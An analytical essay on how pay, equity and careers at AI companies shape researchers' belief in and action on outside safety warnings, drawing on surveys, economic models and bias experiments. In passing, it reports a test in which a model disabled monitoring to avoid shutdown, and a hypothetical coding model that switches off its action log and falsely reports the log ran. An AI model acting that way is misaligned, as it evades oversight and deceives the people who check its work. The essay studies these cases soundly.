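# How employers' incentives affect whether AI researchers act on outside safety warnings

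## What it means to respond to an outside warning

Companies build most of the world's most capable AI models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts industry's share of notable new models in 2024 at 90 percent. Outsiders often warn researchers at these companies that a model, or the whole direction of the research, is dangerous. The companies pay these researchers, promote them and in many cases give them shares. It is an open question whether working at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than at a university or a small nonprofit, changes how a researcher responds to such a warning.

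### Kinds of warning

An outside warning is an argument, test result, incident report or public demand about dangerous AI that comes from people the developer does not employ.

General arguments concern AI systems as a class and come mostly from academics, nonprofit researchers and writers. The best known is that people could lose control of an AI system. Staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding correction would help a capable system achieve almost any goal, so it could develop those aims without anyone intending it. If the system also became more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to stop it or change its goals.

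Researchers call the first half of that argument instrumental convergence, and someone sending a warning cannot assume that the recipient knows it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, and 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

Test results concern a particular model and come from third-party evaluators (such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute), university groups and individuals. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) collect several that are relevant to human control in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model was told that monitoring was on and that pursuing its goal would lead to shutdown, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. They judge that none of these results likely demonstrates an immediate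 risk. They add that outsiders can find this research hard to do, because companies' terms of service often prohibit it and testers risk losing access. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work. Contractors whom the developer pays to test a model are a borderline case, because they work outside the company but have an interest in keeping it as a client.

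An incident report describes something that went wrong in use. Its sender may be a customer, a company that built a product on the model, or anyone the failure harmed. Aviation has a confidential system for such reports, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, and Bommasani and colleagues want something similar for AI. They also find that evaluators lack good channels for reporting a flaw to everyone who needs to know. Without such a channel, a warning may go to whichever researcher the sender knows.

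Scientists, advocacy groups and politicians make public demands for a change in conduct through open letters, petitions or formal inquiries. Some of these are only partly outside warnings. For example, current and former employees of AI companies signed the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" alongside AI researchers.

Comparisons between employers can mislead if their researchers received different kinds of warning. A researcher can rerun a test to check its result but can't check a general argument that way, and a demand may contain no new evidence. If academics seem receptive to an argument and company engineers ignore a petition, the difference may be due to the kind of warning rather than to who employs them.

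### Belief, action and uptake

Responses to an outside warning come at three levels. Belief means the researcher accepts the warning, action means the researcher does something about it, and uptake means the organisation changes what it does.

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator tests a coding model and finds that in 40 of 500 long tasks the model switches off the log that records its actions, then writes in its summary that the log ran throughout. The evaluator sends the transcripts to one researcher each at a university, a nonprofit and the company that built the model.

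All three come to believe the warning after they read the transcripts and rerun some of the tasks. They conclude that the behaviour is real and would matter more in a stronger system. If one of them had found that a bug in the test was switching off the log, that person should have rejected the warning. Because some warnings are wrong, a low rate of acceptance is not a bad sign in itself, and counting who agrees would rate gullible people as responsive.

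The researchers then decide whether to act. If they do, the university researcher studies the behaviour in her next paper, and the nonprofit researcher runs the same tasks on other companies' models and publishes a comparison. The company researcher has options that the others lack. He can work on a fix, ask for a delay to the next release, or raise a concern through the company's internal reporting channel. He can also refuse work, resign or talk to a journalist, but each of those could end his employment.

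The company might respond to the warning by postponing a release, retraining the model, or adding a second log that the model cannot reach. The university could also respond, for example by barring the model from its own machines, but it cannot retrain the model, and only the company can remove the fault. The three cases are therefore less comparable than they look, because acting on the warning takes very little effort at the university and much more at the company.

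A response at one level can also occur without a response at another. The company could add the second log because a large customer insisted on it, while its researcher still thinks the concern is overblown. A researcher can also believe a warning without visibly acting on it. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study commissioned by the US State Department, for which the consultancy Gladstone AI talked to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to Gladstone's chief executive, many of those who shared concerns were weighing how likely they were to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This is his account of private conversations, and telling him was itself a small action, but it is still a reason not to read silence as disbelief.

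Organisations, too, can state a belief without acting on it. In its share prospectus, Anthropic concedes that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public routinely disclose risks at length for investors, and disclosure does not by itself change how a company trains or releases a model.

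### Employers and what they reward

A commercial laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, is a company that builds advanced AI models and depends on revenue or investors. A research-led organisation is a university group, nonprofit or small company whose members are judged mainly on research rather than products. Some organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have moved from one category to the other. An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to its category. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose charter commits it to a public purpose, but it later priced an $81 billion share offering.

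Universities reward grants and peer-reviewed publications, and interviews with researchers suggest that academics are not always free to take up warnings they find convincing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems automating AI research and so speeding up their own improvement. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that raising such scenarios risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers, by contrast, reported that their leaders encouraged the discussion.

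Nonprofits usually live on grants and donations, so their staff have reason to do work that funders value. If a funder cares about AI risk, this incentive could make staff quick to accept warnings, including bad ones. Field and colleagues interviewed only two nonprofit researchers, which is too few to test the idea.

Companies reward work that improves models and products, but their need for money comes first. A startup founder in the same interviews said that the laboratories must raise another $20 billion every year, which means showing investors growth. On safety research, one expert in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that companies have business reasons to give the impression that their models are "extremely robust". Another participant thought that companies doing risky research should work more as academics do. The same interview study also stresses that industry offers data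 from large-scale use and very good researchers.

Corporate and academic researchers' publications also hint at what their employers favour. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared the two groups' papers on generative AI and found that corporate research was especially sparse in many high-risk areas. Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers in the sample dealt with behavioural topics, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. The paper attributes the gaps to commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a concern with the autonomous model itself at the expense of harms from products already in use. If that is right, a company researcher might listen more readily to the evaluator with the missing log than to a psychologist with evidence of dependent users. But publication counts are indirect evidence, and the two figures are hard to compare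 without knowing each group's total output.

### How equity vests

Many AI companies pay staff partly in equity, such as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. Both vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying at the company. Employees who leave lose their unvested equity, the part they have not yet earned.

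Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units have a service condition that takes four years to satisfy, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A second condition required the company's stock-market registration to take effect. If an employee receives 40,000 units that vest in equal yearly parts and resigns after two years, she forfeits 20,000 of them, worth $1.66 million before tax at the November 2026 offering price of $83.

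*Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that holders of Anthropic options had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion or so depended on the holders staying at the company. The IPO filing does not disclose how the gains are divided among individuals, so these totals don't show how much a typical researcher has at stake.

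Researchers can still have a financial stake in the company after their shares vest. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the first quarterly results, and Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that most must schedule later sales well in advance. A researcher can resign without losing vested shares, but still loses money if the share price falls. Both vested and unvested shares can therefore discourage researchers from acting on a warning, though neither penalises them for believing it. Acting could lead to resignation or dismissal, and so to the loss of unvested shares, or it could reduce the value of vested ones. Formal models of incentives and evidence are needed to judge how much these stakes change a decision.

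### Two confounds

Suppose a survey found that company researchers take a certain warning more seriously than academics do. This would not show that commercial employment leaves judgement unharmed or improves it, because there are two other possible explanations for the difference.

People choose their employers, and company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave academia for the leading laboratories. A difference that comes from who joined or stayed, rather than from anything the employer did, is a selection effect. Selection can make a company's researchers more or less concerned about safety, since the company may attract people who want to make AI safe, repel people who think nobody should build it, and lose people whose worries led to no change.

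Company researchers are also closer to the strongest models. A former laboratory researcher in the same study attributed the difference in outlook largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see. Working close to these models may make researchers more concerned, even as their pay and careers discourage them from acting on that concern.

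A rough sum shows the trouble. Say that commercial incentives lower the share of researchers who act on a warning by 20 percentage points, that selection raises it by 15 and that proximity raises it by 10. Company researchers would then come out 5 points ahead, and the survey would hide a large harmful effect of incentives. (The numbers are invented, and the real effects need not simply add.)

Employees' close access to the models makes the effect of incentives harder to isolate, because the employer provides that access too. It should count towards the overall effect of working at a company, but be separated from the effect of the company's incentives. Sceptics in the interviews offered another explanation for insiders' alarm, which is that companies that answer to investors gain from exaggerating how powerful their systems are. On that view, the incentives produce some of the insiders'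 belief.

### The ideal comparison

A clean test of the employer's effect would randomly assign similar researchers to a company, a university or a nonprofit, give them equal access to the model, send them all the evaluator's transcripts, and record what they believe, what they do and what their organisations change. Nobody can assign jobs at random, but a weaker study could follow researchers who change employer and give them comparable warnings before and after the move, though they would have chosen when to move. No published example of either study has come to light, though one may exist.

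The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Field's 2025 survey, which randomised the warning but did not vary the employer. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four passages and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophic risk, was the baseline. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the data were too weak to establish an effect.

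That survey result is very weak evidence about employers. About 16% of respondents worked in industry, which is 18 people if the total was 111. There may have been only 14, because the published percentages for the four career groups fit a total of 86, not 111. In that case, each of the four passages had only three or four industry readers. The survey also measured what respondents believed minutes after a short reading, and didn't require them to act on it.

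Other kinds of evidence have to stand in for the missing test, and each gives up a different part of it.

| Kind of evidence | Level it mainly reaches | What it offers | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | All three, as predictions | A mechanism and a direction | The size of the effect |
| Experiments and other industries | Belief and action | Better grounds for inferring cause | AI researchers and AI risks |
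| Studies of talking to AI researchers | Belief | The right people hearing real arguments | Random assignment of employers |
| Surveys and interviews | Belief, and reasons for not acting | Comparison across employers | Control of either confound |
| Company histories | Uptake | One organisation before and after it became commercial | A way to separate money from everything else that changed |
| Petitions, resignations and dismissals | Action | Behaviour at real personal cost | The people who acted privately or kept quiet |
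| Outside campaigns and investigations | Uptake | A dated demand and a dated answer | Knowledge of what the company would have done anyway |
| Institutional designs | Action and uptake | Differences in rules and protections | Random assignment of those rules |

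## Theory: how pay, careers and competition could change a response

An employer's incentives could affect whether a researcher believes an outside warning, whether he acts on it, or whether the company takes it up. In the case of the missing log, the company researcher's shares might make him doubt the transcripts. He might instead believe them but be unwilling to speak, or he might speak to a manager who has no authority to delay the release. The evaluator who sent the transcripts would get no reply in any of these cases, but each would need a different remedy.

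### Pay and belief

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one has an interest in, and it can change what a researcher believes without any dishonesty. Suppose a researcher with shares in his employer reads a warning that, if true, means his project does harm and his shares are worth less than he thought. He wants it to be false, so he checks it more strictly than he would check a flattering result. Almost every test has a weakness, and when he finds one, he stops looking and concludes that the warning is weak. A nonprofit researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous could make the opposite mistake and stop checking as soon as the test transcripts look alarming.

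Pay should bias a researcher's judgement of a safety warning more when the warning rests on a general argument than when it rests on a test the researcher can rerun. Economists have found in experiments that money can bias judgement, though their subjects were not AI researchers.

Secrecy can also weaken a researcher's belief in a warning. An outsider usually sees only released models, so he may describe a fault that the company has already fixed. The researcher notices the error and discounts the rest of the warning. His contract forbids him to discuss unreleased work, so he doesn't correct the sender, and the next warning contains the same error.

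Contracts can also deter employees who believe a warning from sharing information that would confirm it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff with confidentiality agreements might fear that sharing information, even with external reviewers, would breach their contracts. Trade-secret law could have a similar effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, notes that one might expect this law to bind safety-minded workers to their employers' economic interests. The paper also cites a legal argument by Keller and Aplin that democratic governance should shape the scope of trade-secret rights, which would leave room for targeted disclosures about how AI systems behave.

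### When denial spreads through a company

Motivated reasoning can also spread from one person to another. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a model of when this happens.

In the model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same news about it. With probability g the news is good, and a unit of effort is worth G. Otherwise the news is bad, and a unit of effort does damage D. Each person then accepts the news or denies it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. People who accept bad news stop working, while people who deny it keep working. The results arrive later, and until then everyone feels hope or dread about them. Denial is tempting because it replaces dread with hope, but it leads people to put effort into a bad project.

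A share w of each person's result depends on what colleagues do. Someone who accepts bad news while colleagues deny it has to face both that the project is bad and that everyone else is making it worse. If the colleagues also accept the news and stop, that person only has to face that the project is bad. Denial by others therefore makes denial more attractive whenever carrying on after bad news harms the group (D is above zero). Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If carrying on would still benefit the group, the effect reverses, because colleagues' optimism then improves everyone's prospects and makes the bad news easier to accept.

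When the effect is strong enough, the same group could settle into either habit, with everyone accepting bad news or everyone denying it. In simplified notation, this can happen if

(1 − g) × (G + D) < w × D

and if people's taste for hopeful feelings falls within a certain range. The right side is the damage that colleagues' denial does to each person. The left side represents the ordinary attraction of thinking the project is good, which exists whatever colleagues do.

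Suppose, with invented numbers, that g = 0.9, G = 10 and D = 5. The left side is then 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If half of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 2.5 and the condition holds. If only a fifth does, the right side is 1 and the condition fails. Suppose also that a unit of effort lowers a person's payoff by 1, that denial has no direct effect on it, that there is no discounting, and that hope and dread have a weight of 0.33 relative to the results themselves. In the closely tied group, denial then leaves a person 0.2 worse off if colleagues accept the bad news and 0.13 better off if they deny it. In the loosely tied group, denial doesn't make a person better off in either case.

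So the model predicts more denial in a firm whose members share its losses. Shares that staff cannot yet sell would expose them to those losses, but so would specialised skills and professional reputation, which academics also have. The model also predicts more denial when the payoff from success is larger. Bénabou thinks the organisations most at risk are those with a new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster. He adds that "can-do" optimism can help a young venture but become dangerous as the organisation grows and takes on riskier projects.

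The model also has implications for who should receive a warning and when. Workers can lose their jobs because of managers' mistakes, while workers' mistakes do managers much less harm, so workers tend to copy their managers' attitude to bad news and have little influence on it in return. People who have already put in their effort gain nothing from hearing the bad news again, and they may refuse to listen or try to silence whoever brings it. An outside warning should therefore do better before a company has spent heavily on an AI model than afterwards. When D is above zero, denial lowers the group's expected welfare across good and bad news together, so members would gain by agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, even though they might all want to ignore them later.

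A more frightening warning could make a group more or less likely to accept it. In the closely tied group above, raising D from 5 to 8 makes denial so harmful that acceptance becomes the only stable habit. But Bénabou finds that if members' fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial.

Applying this to AI takes care because D counts only damage to the group's own members. If a model harms the public while the company keeps making money, carrying on still benefits the staff, so the theory predicts no contagion. The theory fits better where a failure would ruin the company. Human extinction is a harder case, since university researchers would share the loss and are just as unable to prevent it alone. The main difference is then that company staff with shares stand to gain more. Bénabou's evidence for denial across whole firms came from case studies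 and official investigations, and he noted that nobody had yet studied it formally at that level.

### The price of acting

A researcher who believes the warning still has to decide whether to act. As a rough model, he acts if

p × V > q × L

where p is the chance that acting changes the decision, V is what the change is worth to him, q is the chance that acting costs him his job, and L is what he would lose with it.

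Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.1 for both a company researcher, who would lose $3 million, mostly in unvested equity, and a nonprofit researcher, who would lose $100,000. For the company researcher to act, p × V then has to exceed $300,000, compared with $10,000 for the nonprofit researcher. If the change is worth the same to both, the company researcher is more ready to act only if his p is more than 30 times hers.

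| What the change is worth (V) | p must exceed, company | p must exceed, nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | 100%, so he never acts | 3.3% |
| $1 million | 30% | 1% |
| $10 million | 3% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 0.3% | 0.01% |

With these numbers, equity is enough to keep mildly worried people quiet, but it has much less effect on anyone who thinks a catastrophe is at stake. It should also deter people more from talking to a journalist than from asking a question in a meeting, because q is far higher for talking to a journalist.

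L falls each time shares vest, unless the company grants new ones. Legal protection can lower q, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concludes that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation could make them significantly more likely to report wrongdoing. If protection cut q to 0.01, the company researcher's threshold would drop to $30,000. Vested shares affect V instead. If he holds $5 million of them and delaying a release would lower the share price by 4%, securing the delay would cost him $200,000, which he has to subtract from what the change is worth to him.

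Losing $3 million also matters less to someone who already has $20 million. In a reply to Vojta Kovařík's post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who writes as leogao guessed that quite a few people there, especially senior ones, are no longer driven by financial gain. Leogao reasoned that very capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years to retire or found a company. High pay could therefore make some researchers more independent once they have received it.

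### Careers and colleagues

Most ways of acting on an outside warning don't put a researcher's job at risk, but they take time. A researcher who spends a month on a warning has a month less for the work that earns promotion. If colleagues who ignored the warning advance faster, others learn to ignore the next one. This pressure first changes what researchers do, and may later change what they believe if they come to think that whatever their colleagues ignore is unimportant.

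*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews with product managers, found such an incentive in product managers' work on generative AI. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Product managers have to get products out, so their incentive is probably stronger than researchers'. But leogao describes something similar at OpenAI, where people gain promotion and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, and safety research gets a large boost if it improves the model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current product. Researchers there would therefore be rewarded for acting on a warning about the missing log, since customers would object to false logs, but would gain little from acting on one about a system that doesn't exist yet.

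Colleagues' financial interests matter too. *Third-party compliance reviews* suggests that staff may censor themselves when everyone gains financially from a release or a rise in the company's value. Someone who asks for a three-month delay is then asking friends to accept a financial loss.

University researchers also care about their peers' approval, as the PhD student's fear of seeming a crackpot suggests, but they risk losing it over different warnings than company researchers do. A company researcher might talk freely about AI systems speeding up their own improvement but hesitate over a demand to postpone a product.

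### Shared responsibility and careless rivals

Some mechanisms, such as dividing responsibility between teams, mainly affect uptake. In a large company, one team trains the model, another builds the coding product, a third tests it and an executive approves the release. When the evaluator's transcripts reach the training team, they reply that logging is the product team's responsibility. The product team say that the behaviour comes from training, and the testers say that their job is to measure it. Everyone may be telling the truth and believe the warning, yet nobody has both the duty and the authority to act. The study of product managers found a similar problem, in that responsibility for ethical oversight didn't match rewards and the required actions were often unclear.

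The legal scholar John Hasnas (2019) argues that people cannot use a corporation to do wrong with impunity, because it pays damages and fines and the public blames it for what its employees do. These consequences give executives a reason to assign the problem to someone. The incentive is weaker for a very large harm. A company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

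A researcher who fully accepts a warning may still not act on it if he believes a less careful rival would build the system anyway. He expects that if his company slows down, another will take its customers and release something worse, so he concludes that stopping would achieve nothing or do harm. In the formula, p becomes the chance of a safer outcome in the world, which may be close to zero even if he could easily change his own company's decision.

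Leogao reports that people at OpenAI "absolutely do" justify their work in this way. The reasoning could be correct, and another commenter on the post thinks it is sensible for anyone who knows that their company will use its power well. But the same commenter worries that staff at so many companies believe their own employer would do better than its replacement. Some of them are probably wrong, and people who own shares in their employer are poorly placed to judge which ones. A university researcher can also tell herself that someone else will write the paper, but she has less money at stake.

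### What favours the company researcher

Better information affects how strongly a researcher believes a warning. A company researcher can rerun the evaluator's test on the model's unreleased successor, look at the training data, and find out whether the behaviour is getting worse. If the warning is right, he has more reason than an academic to be sure of it.

Researchers' leverage over a release affects whether they act, and could outweigh the loss of equity. Suppose the nonprofit researcher thinks that publishing her comparison has a 1% chance of changing the release. The company researcher then needs a chance above 30% to be more willing to act than she is. Someone who helps approve releases may well have that chance, but one engineer among thousands probably doesn't. Working at the same company could therefore make one person more responsive than an outsider and another less so.

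Fear of liability and lost reputation mostly affects uptake. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, lists customer trust, brand reputation and lower legal risk among the arguments that could persuade companies to invest in responsible practice. Several of the studies it covers report that teams became more motivated once customers took a concrete interest. A warning that customers repeat should therefore be more effective than the same warning from an evaluator alone. But practitioners in many of the studies thought profit-based arguments were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. In the missing-log case, surface compliance might mean correcting the false summary while leaving the model able to switch off the log.

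A response is also more likely where founders and staff joined because of the risk. They already believe the general argument and put a high value on acting, so V is large. If Bénabou is right about managers, employees should be more willing to accept bad news when their founders accept it.

Leogao's account of OpenAI doesn't fit that prediction easily. Leogao guesses that most people there don't take existential risk from advanced AI seriously. Another commenter found this insane, given that the heads of the laboratories keep saying in public that they could cause human extinction. The model could still explain such disbelief, because its workers respond to what a manager does after bad news. A chief executive who warns of extinction and keeps building could look to them like someone who doesn't believe the warning. Leogao's simpler explanation is that for most people a job is just a job,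 and leaders find it very hard to make employees believe specific things.

### Imposing constraints or changing what people want

An outsider who wants AI researchers to act on a safety warning can try to change the researchers' incentives or influence what they themselves want. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2017) calls the first kind of measure extrinsic and the second intrinsic.

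Extrinsic measures come from outside the AI community. They may be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which encourage or discourage them. Both generally rest on the assumption that developers don't want to build the safer design, so both need a way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures are meant to make developers want the safer design. Baum's examples include building social norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message to appeal to them, and stigmatizing harmful work.

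Baum argues that people's reactions can decide whether an extrinsic measure works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement, because people accept them. A measure that people resent can leave things worse than before. Some expect, for instance, that a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against the ban. In the same way, a rule that researchers take as an insult could undermine the goodwill that an intrinsic measure depends on. Baum's flag example doesn't support the stronger theory that rules and payments wear away people's existing concern even when people don't resent the measures.

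A reward for whistleblowers shows how extrinsic and intrinsic measures might conflict. A payment of $500,000 would exceed the company researcher's $300,000 threshold, but it would also give his colleagues a reason to suspect his motives, and a warning they distrust is less likely to change their beliefs. Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on and took his examples from other fields, so the size of any such backlash in AI is unknown. His distinction also explains why an intrinsic measure might fail on its own. A respected messenger can raise V by convincing a researcher that the problem is serious, but the researcher would still face a loss of $3 million.

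### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Kovařík argues in his post that a company could take risks that virtually all its employees oppose. He imagines a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with nothing happening otherwise, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Assuming that losing 20% of its market share would reduce its value by 20%, the company would lose only 10% of its value on average by risking disaster, so it takes the risk. Its employees would die in the disaster, so they should prefer to lose the market share.

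He then lists ways the company might gamble anyway, even without a conspiracy. One is a duty to serve shareholders, although he is unsure how much that matters in practice. Another is hiring. Suppose 1,000 applicants estimate the risk, and 200 wrongly put it below 1%. If the company hires only from those 200, its staff will sincerely think the gamble is safe. It could also hire people who are shy about speaking up.

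Dismissal creates a coordination problem. If the company replaces anyone who refuses to help, refusing alone seems pointless because the next person will comply, so p is close to zero for each employee. If most of the team refused together, p would be high and q low, since the company could hardly dismiss them all. Kovařík concedes that the company loses time and probably skill even when it replaces one person, and he advises people to refuse work they oppose. The company could also divide information between teams. If recognising the danger requires three facts and three teams each know only one, nobody will recognise it.

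Leogao agrees with only part of this. Leogao calls selective hiring "very real" but attributes much of it to self-selection, since many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI and others leave, largely from stress. Leogao thinks divided information probably matters little, because teams in any big company fail to talk to each other, and doubts that secrecy determines whether people worry. Leogao also thinks people don't really get fired for caring about existential risk, apart from one case with complicated circumstances.

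If most of OpenAI's staff don't take the risk seriously, as leogao guesses, then the company isn't overriding their wishes. The problem would be what the staff believe, which could be explained entirely by who chooses to work there and who gets hired. The commenter who discussed rivals proposed a different correction, that many employees know the work is risky but support it because they think a worse company would gain if theirs failed. On either account, the staff are still acting responsibly by their own standards, but they agree with what the company is doing.

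Kovařík also accepts that his theory is hard to refute. A company might select for compliant people through something as vague as "culture fit", and a critic who finds no sign of one mechanism can always propose a subtler one. He presents the list as proof that such a company could exist, and concedes that the overall effect in real companies might even be to encourage responsible behaviour. The list does show that such a company is possible, so the good character of a company's researchers is weak evidence about how the company will behave. It doesn't show whether any AI company fits the description, and on that question leogao offers one employee's guesses about one employer.

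Because of the coordination problem, an evaluator who privately convinces 50 researchers may get no response. None of them knows about the others, so each still thinks that acting alone would achieve nothing. If they learn that they agree, each has a better chance of changing the decision and less reason to fear being fired.

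## Experiments and evidence from other industries

Experimenters can randomly assign people an interest in a conclusion, which nobody can do with jobs at AI companies. If people with the interest judge the same evidence differently from those without it, and chance can't explain the difference, the interest caused it. But the subjects are mostly students who play for small stakes and drop the role within hours or days. Studies of drug trials, corporate fraud and biologists' job offers involve real careers and money, but they don't assign interests at random.

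### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Both paid legal fees for delay. If they never agreed, the payment was the amount a judge had chosen after reading the same material. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for a close guess.

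The experiment varied only when students learned their role. Half knew it before they read the testimony, and the other half learned it after reading everything and writing down their guesses. The reasoning behind this design, according to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

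About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle, compared with about 6% of the others. The first group also disagreed much more about what the judge had awarded. The students earned a bonus for a close guess, so they had no reason to exaggerate their guesses, and the gap probably reflects what they believed. The same kind of motivated reasoning might lead a company researcher to doubt a sound warning.

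A later replication found a much weaker effect, so the direction of the original result looks more reliable than its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and students who knew their roles first again settled less often. But a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate.

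Taking a side may bias people even when they gain nothing from it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading US law schools. In groups of three, one student argued for the government in an insider trading case, one argued for the defendant and one played the judge. The students then predicted, in an anonymous survey, who would win at the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Students who played judges fell in between. In most semesters, students had their roles for no more than about 40 minutes.

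Spamann doubts that motive explains this. In related experiments, people stayed biased after their role had ended and they no longer had a reason to distort anything. He thinks they may instead have fitted the evidence into one coherent story. If he is right, removing a company researcher's shares wouldn't remove the bias, because spending his days defending a model also gives him a side. A nonprofit researcher who spends her days arguing that models are dangerous would have a side too.

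Neither result shows what happens over a career. Spamann's students had no earlier commitment to their side, whereas AI researchers have often defended theirs for years. The bias didn't obviously grow with time, though. Students given their roles five days ahead were less divided than those given them half an hour ahead, but the two groups studied in different semesters and read different materials. Real lawyers' predictions also favour their own side, but as Spamann points out, they may have chosen that side because they already agreed with it. Researchers may likewise have joined a company because they already agreed with its views.

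Experienced negotiators may also make self-serving judgements of fairness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found such judgements in pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. Autor cautions that these negotiators may have answered strategically.

### Reducing the bias

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Spamann showed a random half of the students in two semesters a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect. When Babcock and Loewenstein warned bargainers about self-serving bias, the bargainers expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

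A more demanding exercise worked much better. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), *Creating Convergence*, 49 pairs of business students negotiated the same motorcycle case for points towards a course grade. In 23 of the pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 1 of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and about $21,800 in the others.

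The sample was small, and nobody appears to have tried the exercise on AI researchers. The instructions also mentioned that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, which could have changed the guesses directly. Still, the result suggests how an evaluator might approach a researcher at the company that built the model with the missing log. She could ask him to write down the three best reasons to think the fault is serious before he looks for flaws in her test, which would probably help more than reminding him that he owns shares.

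### Whether the incentive or the evidence comes first

The lawsuit experiments gave people a side and a reward together, while *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of money more directly. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on their recommendation. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. The experiments had more than 2,000 participants in total, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors*.

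An adviser who only wanted the money could have taken it in either order. The order mattered, which suggests that many advisers had to convince themselves first, and that is harder after an honest look at the evidence.

*Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2020) found the order effect again in a larger set of experiments with 8,923 advisers, some of whom worked in finance, insurance or law. Each adviser recommended product A or product B. Product A was an urn with three $2 balls and two worthless ones, so a draw was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to have two or four $2 balls, and the adviser saw one ball drawn from it.

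Seeing one ball is enough to determine which urn is better for the client. If it is a $2 ball, the chance that B is the good urn rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a draw from B is worth about $1.33, so B is better. If the ball is worthless, the chance falls to 1/4 and a draw from B is worth $1.00, so A is better. When the commission favored the worse urn, advisers who saw the ball before learning about the commission were more likely to recommend the better one. When the commission favored the better urn, the order made no difference.

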